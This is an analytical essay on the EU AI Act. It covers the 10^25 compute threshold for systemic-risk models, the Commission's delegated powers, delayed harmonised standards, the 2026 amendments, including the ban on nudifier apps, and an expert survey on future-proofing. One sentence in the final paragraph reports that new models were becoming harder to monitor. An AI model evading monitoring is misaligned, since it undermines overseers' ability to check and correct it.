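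Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers often know this before training ends because they allocate computing capacity in advance. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the arguments do not convince the Commission, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

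The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as the number of users, the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

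### Is training computation still a good measure?

The threshold was meant to single out the leading models. In December 2023 the Commission said that it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, and developers have released many more since.

Critics are more worried about the models the threshold misses. Caputo (2025) points to reasoning models, which become more capable by doing extra computation each time someone uses them. The Act counts only computation before release. CERRE, the think tank that published Schnurr's paper, argued in November 2025 that newer techniques break the link between training computation and risk. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate those outputs but does not mention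 the much larger amount used to train the large model. Defossez and Napier add that developers can design their models to stay just below the threshold.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025 and built on DeepSeek-V3, is a good example of the critics' point. It matched o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on several mathematics and programming tests, although its base model was trained with about a third of the computation set as the threshold.

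The Commission's power to change the threshold answers only part of the criticism, because no single threshold can solve both problems. Raising it would remove older and weaker models from the class, but would also exclude more efficient models. Lowering it would include the efficient models, along with dozens that nobody considers dangerous.

The Commission's other powers address more of the problem. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the Commission, mentions that it could introduce additional thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. Article 51 also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators, which could measure what a model can do when it is allowed to reason at length. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer keeps it just below the threshold. Even before the Commission acts, a provider with an efficient but very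 capable model is not exempt from the duty to notify, because that duty depends on high-impact capabilities and the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. In practice, the provider would decide whether its own model qualifies, and the Commission would need enough information and expertise to disagree.

People also disagree about what the threshold is for. The Act compares a model with the most advanced models at the time, which suggests that the threshold should rise as they improve. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2024 does not become harmless because a better one appears in 2026. The Commission's questions and answers mention "potential societal adaptation" as a reason why the class may change. That seems a better basis for removing older models from the class, provided society has learned to cope with them. On this view, the Commission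 might have left the threshold at 10^25 out of prudence as well as neglect.

### How much the Commission has used its powers

The power to move the threshold has applied since August 2025. The official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still has the original figure, and an act adopted the next day would not normally have taken effect until late October. The Commission's May 2026 review proposed no changes to Annex III. By that summer, neither of the two powers that the Commission cites on its help page as proof that the Act is adaptable had produced a change, so there was no completed case to show how long one takes. The additions and amendments marked in the consolidated text come from the Digital Omnibus, which is ordinary legislation.

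Designations are harder to trace, because each is a decision about one model and doesn't change the text of the Act. They should appear in the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish under Article 52. Designation may be the Commission's fastest tool, because it has no three-month objection period.

The Commission has to amend the threshold only "when necessary", so the fact that it has not used this power does not prove that reading "future-proof" as "able to be updated" is wrong. But there is a fairly strong case that some change is necessary. In its own questions and answers, the Commission says the aim is to single out the most advanced models, and the threshold no longer does that because dozens of models have crossed it. If officials think the wider class is justified for other reasons, they could say so and add indicators that fit those reasons.

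### The democratic objection

If the Commission used its powers more freely, it would instead face the complaint that officials were making political choices without a parliamentary debate. A delegated act has no public readings, and Parliament cannot amend it. Parliament can block it only by an absolute majority within a few months. Members who dislike one provision of an otherwise useful act must therefore accept or reject the whole act.

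Defenders of delegation can answer that Parliament and the Council chose which powers to give, can take them back at any time, and have access to the drafting. According to Zenner, both should receive the documents at the same time as the national experts, and their own experts should have access to the meetings. Zenner is more concerned about how the powers were distributed. In many chapters, the drafters replaced the AI Board, which represents the member states, with the Commission's AI Office, in some cases after the political agreement of December 2023. Zenner suspects that the member states gave up many of their competences without realising it.

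The objection is stronger for some powers than for others. Moving the computing threshold is largely a technical matter and affects a small number of mostly very large companies. Declaring a new use high-risk, or deleting an exemption, can impose heavy costs on thousands of firms and determine how much protection a job applicant or a debtor gets. Voters might reasonably expect their representatives to debate those choices in public. The treaty partly addresses this concern by preventing the Commission from deciding essential elements, and the Act does so by confining it to the existing areas of Annex III. These limits also restrict how far the Commission can claim that the Act is future-proof, because politically important changes are more likely to need a new law.

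## Standards, postponed deadlines and the 2026 amendments

The third device behind the "future-proof" claim is the use of harmonised standards. For high-risk systems, the AI Act states the results a provider must achieve, and European standards bodies write the standards that supply the technical detail. If engineers find a better way to measure bias, the standards body can revise the standard. Unlike a delegated act, this revision does not change the text of the Act. EU product legislation has worked like this since 1985.

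### From legal requirement to standard

Article 10 of the Act, for example, requires that the data used to train and test a high-risk system be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants cannot tell from those words how many older applicants its data should include, or which statistical test would settle the matter. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how a standard comes to fill such a gap:

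1. The Commission sends a request to a recognised standards body. Its request on AI covers Articles 10 to 15, which run from data quality to accuracy and cybersecurity, as well as quality management and conformity assessment.
2. Experts in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, draft the standard. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
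3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Providers that follow the standard then enjoy a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume their systems meet the requirements it covers.

A provider may ignore the standard and prove in some other way that its data are good enough, but it must then work out for itself what Article 10 requires.

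In principle, this arrangement supports both the scope and updating readings of "future-proof". The phrase "sufficiently representative" can apply to techniques not yet invented, and standards can change without a new law. But every new or revised standard has to go through much the same steps, and the first round has been very slow.

The Commission made its request in May 2023, about a year before the co-legislators adopted the Act, so the experts began work without a final legal text. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and extended the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. It gives providers the presumption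 of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development, so the recruiting company had no harmonised standard on what counts as representative data.

The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by then. It refers providers to a code of practice, which cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

### Private bodies and questions of rights

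Deciding what "sufficiently representative" means is partly a statistical question and partly a question of who should bear the risk of a wrongful rejection. The experts might compare a recruiting tool's training data with the whole population, with past applicants or with qualified applicants, and each choice would protect different people. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. She noted that following a standard can be the only practical way for a company to show that it complies. The Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law".

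Anjinho was opening an inquiry into a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group said that large technology companies dominated the committee, and objected that the committee's membership and minutes were not public. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

In its defence, the European Commission describes standardisation as a private, "market driven and consensus-based" activity whose technical content it has no power to write. But it monitors the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered with the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Elected politicians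 therefore have less control over a standard than over a delegated act, which Parliament can block.

In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, Anjinho acknowledged the Commission's efforts to include more groups but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards, but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced.

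The objection is stronger for data quality and human oversight than for, say, encryption. Publishing names and minutes would take little time, but giving more groups real influence over the drafting would probably delay the already late standards further. The Commission may therefore have to choose between legitimacy and the speed that its claim relies on.

### How the deadlines moved

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. A Commission spokesperson replied within days that there would be no pause and no grace period. In November the Commission nevertheless proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules would have applied a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by final dates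 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped this mechanism and made the final dates the fixed start dates.

Parliament approved the law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the press release in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
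|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in operation per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

In the recitals of the 2026 law, the European Parliament and Council blame the postponement on late standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. They also mention the late arrival of "common specifications", the Act's own remedy for missing standards. Under Article 41, the Commission can write these specifications itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline, and following them gives the same presumption of conformity as following the standards. The Commission turned to new legislation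 instead. It may have had good reasons, since writing specifications for so many requirements is also slow, but the remedy adds little to the Act's flexibility if officials cannot use it in time.

The delay also lets more systems escape the high-risk rules. Under Article 111, a system already on sale when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and the recitals extend this exemption to further units of the same model. A recruiting tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

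### The ban on "nudifier" apps

The 2026 law added two prohibitions to Article 5, which the Commission cannot amend by delegated act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It has also banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material, with a narrow exception for activities such as police work and safety testing.

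A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A company that sells an image generator for advertising could therefore break the ban by leaving out effective filters. This second test departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose. People and companies that use a system break the ban only if they use it to make such material.

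The European Parliament and Council justify the ban by "technological and societal developments" since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include it. The immediate cause was probably that users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children around the turn of the year. The Commission's own review identified the same gap but reached the Council only in May 2026, the month negotiators agreed on the text.

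An app called DeepNude was already turning photographs of clothed women into fake nudes in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. Legislators also knew about the harm. In May 2024, a month before the date of the AI Act, they adopted a directive on violence against women that makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. The original Act dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which do little for the person depicted. By 2026 the tools had become better, easier to use and available inside mass-market products. The ban therefore corrects an omission in the original Act more than it responds to new technology, although the technology's spread made the omission much more harmful.

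### Machinery and the new delegated powers

The legislators also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, to Section B, where they take effect only through the product's own legislation. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. In its example, a forklift truck's AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer would have had to test the system and keep records. Ståhl and Romani say lobbying by the machinery industry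 led to the change, which leaves these safeguards uncertain. Manufacturers can meanwhile rely on standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee".

Workers have lost certainty about what the high-risk rules for machinery will require. The European Parliament and Council require a "level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, but the Commission still has to write the requirements, and it could write weaker ones. Workers have not lost an existing protection, because the original rules had not started to apply. The replacement rules are also due on the same day as those for other Annex I products. Ståhl and Romani rightly say that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The legislators list some of them in their recitals, such as allowing a manufacturer to include AI risks in its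 existing risk management.

The 2026 law also gave the Commission two new delegated powers under the AI Act itself:

- **Overlapping product rules.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws protect people at least as well as particular high-risk requirements, so that those requirements can be limited.
- **Categories for outside assessors.** The Commission can amend a new Annex XIV, which sorts AI systems into types so that assessment bodies can state which ones they are qualified to examine.

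Only the power over Annex XIV is meant to address technical progress. The annex has separate codes for symbolic AI, machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The Act thus lists AI techniques again, as the 2021 proposal did, but the new list does not affect which systems the law covers.

### Does amendment disprove the claim?

The Act is not future-proof on the no-amendment reading, because legislators amended it within two years. On the other readings, it matters why they amended it and whether the Act's own powers would have been enough to make the same changes.

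| Change in 2026 | Main cause | Role of new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk rules | Late standards and late national authorities | None |
| Ban on nudifiers and generators of child abuse material | A known harm left out in 2024 | Some, as the tools improved and spread |
| Machinery moved to its own law | Overlapping rules and industry pressure | Very little |
| Weaker duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Compliance costs | None |
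| Simpler paperwork for more small and mid-sized firms | Compliance costs | None |
| Wider supervision by the AI Office | More consistent enforcement | Some, as general-purpose models entered more products |

New technology played a small part in the amendments. The legislators did not change the definition of an AI system or the main duties of GPAI providers, so the amendments are weak evidence that technology has overtaken the Act's scope. They are much stronger evidence against the updating reading, because the Commission could not have moved the deadlines or added the ban by delegated act, and the standards that were supposed to make the requirements workable did not exist.

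The official case for the amendments is that they are targeted and leave the Act's risk-based approach in place. Applying the high-risk rules without standards or functioning authorities would have raised costs and left companies with little idea of how to comply. This is a reasonable argument for postponement but a poor one for calling the Act future-proof, because legislators can postpone and amend any law.

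Raposo and the trade unions criticise the 2026 law from opposite directions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates, especially through its excessive demands on high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only bought time. This describes the new deadlines fairly, since the requirements after the delay are largely the same, but it fits the ban and the treatment of machinery less well. Her complaint also differs from the charge that the Act will become obsolete, because a law can be too demanding from its first day and remain so for decades.

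### What experts expected to matter

In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked experts what would make EU regulation of AI future-proof (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. They invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 different people. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

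In the second round, 18 experts rated how important six factors were for keeping the regulation future-proof and flexible, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important):

| Factor | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 4.44 |
| Updates through delegated and implementing acts | 3.94 |
| Technology-neutral definition of AI | 3.61 |
| Risk-based approach | 3.61 |
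| Standardisation with industry | 3.56 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 3.39 |

With so few answers, the differences among the lower five mean little. Enforcement resources have a clearer lead, which supports the main finding of Ojanen and colleagues that a law's durability depends more on its enforcement and implementation than on its drafting. The Commission's three devices (the neutral definition, the delegated acts and the standards) all scored lower. Most of the experts (80%) also disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, which in the question's wording included standards and codes of practice.

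The panel was small and mostly academics, policymakers and think-tank staff, who may trust public authorities more than companies do. Ojanen and colleagues reply that industry also wants legal certainty and so has an interest in good implementation. The experts judged what matters in principle, before anyone could see how the Act would work. Later events fit their answer fairly well, since missing authorities and standards delayed the high-risk rules while the wording of the requirements stayed mostly unchanged.

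Ojanen and colleagues feared that the Digital Omnibus would strip authorities of enforcement tools. The adopted law delayed enforcement of the high-risk rules but gave the AI Office wider powers over many systems built on general-purpose models, including the power to inspect premises and impose fines. Under the law, the office must have adequate resources, but the EU's budget procedure determines the amount.

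By late November 2026, attention had moved to how the Commission would use such powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed no proposal to amend the Act again among its official developments. The Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups, researchers and members of Parliament called for full enforcement of the rules for the most capable models. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the figures for computing power.
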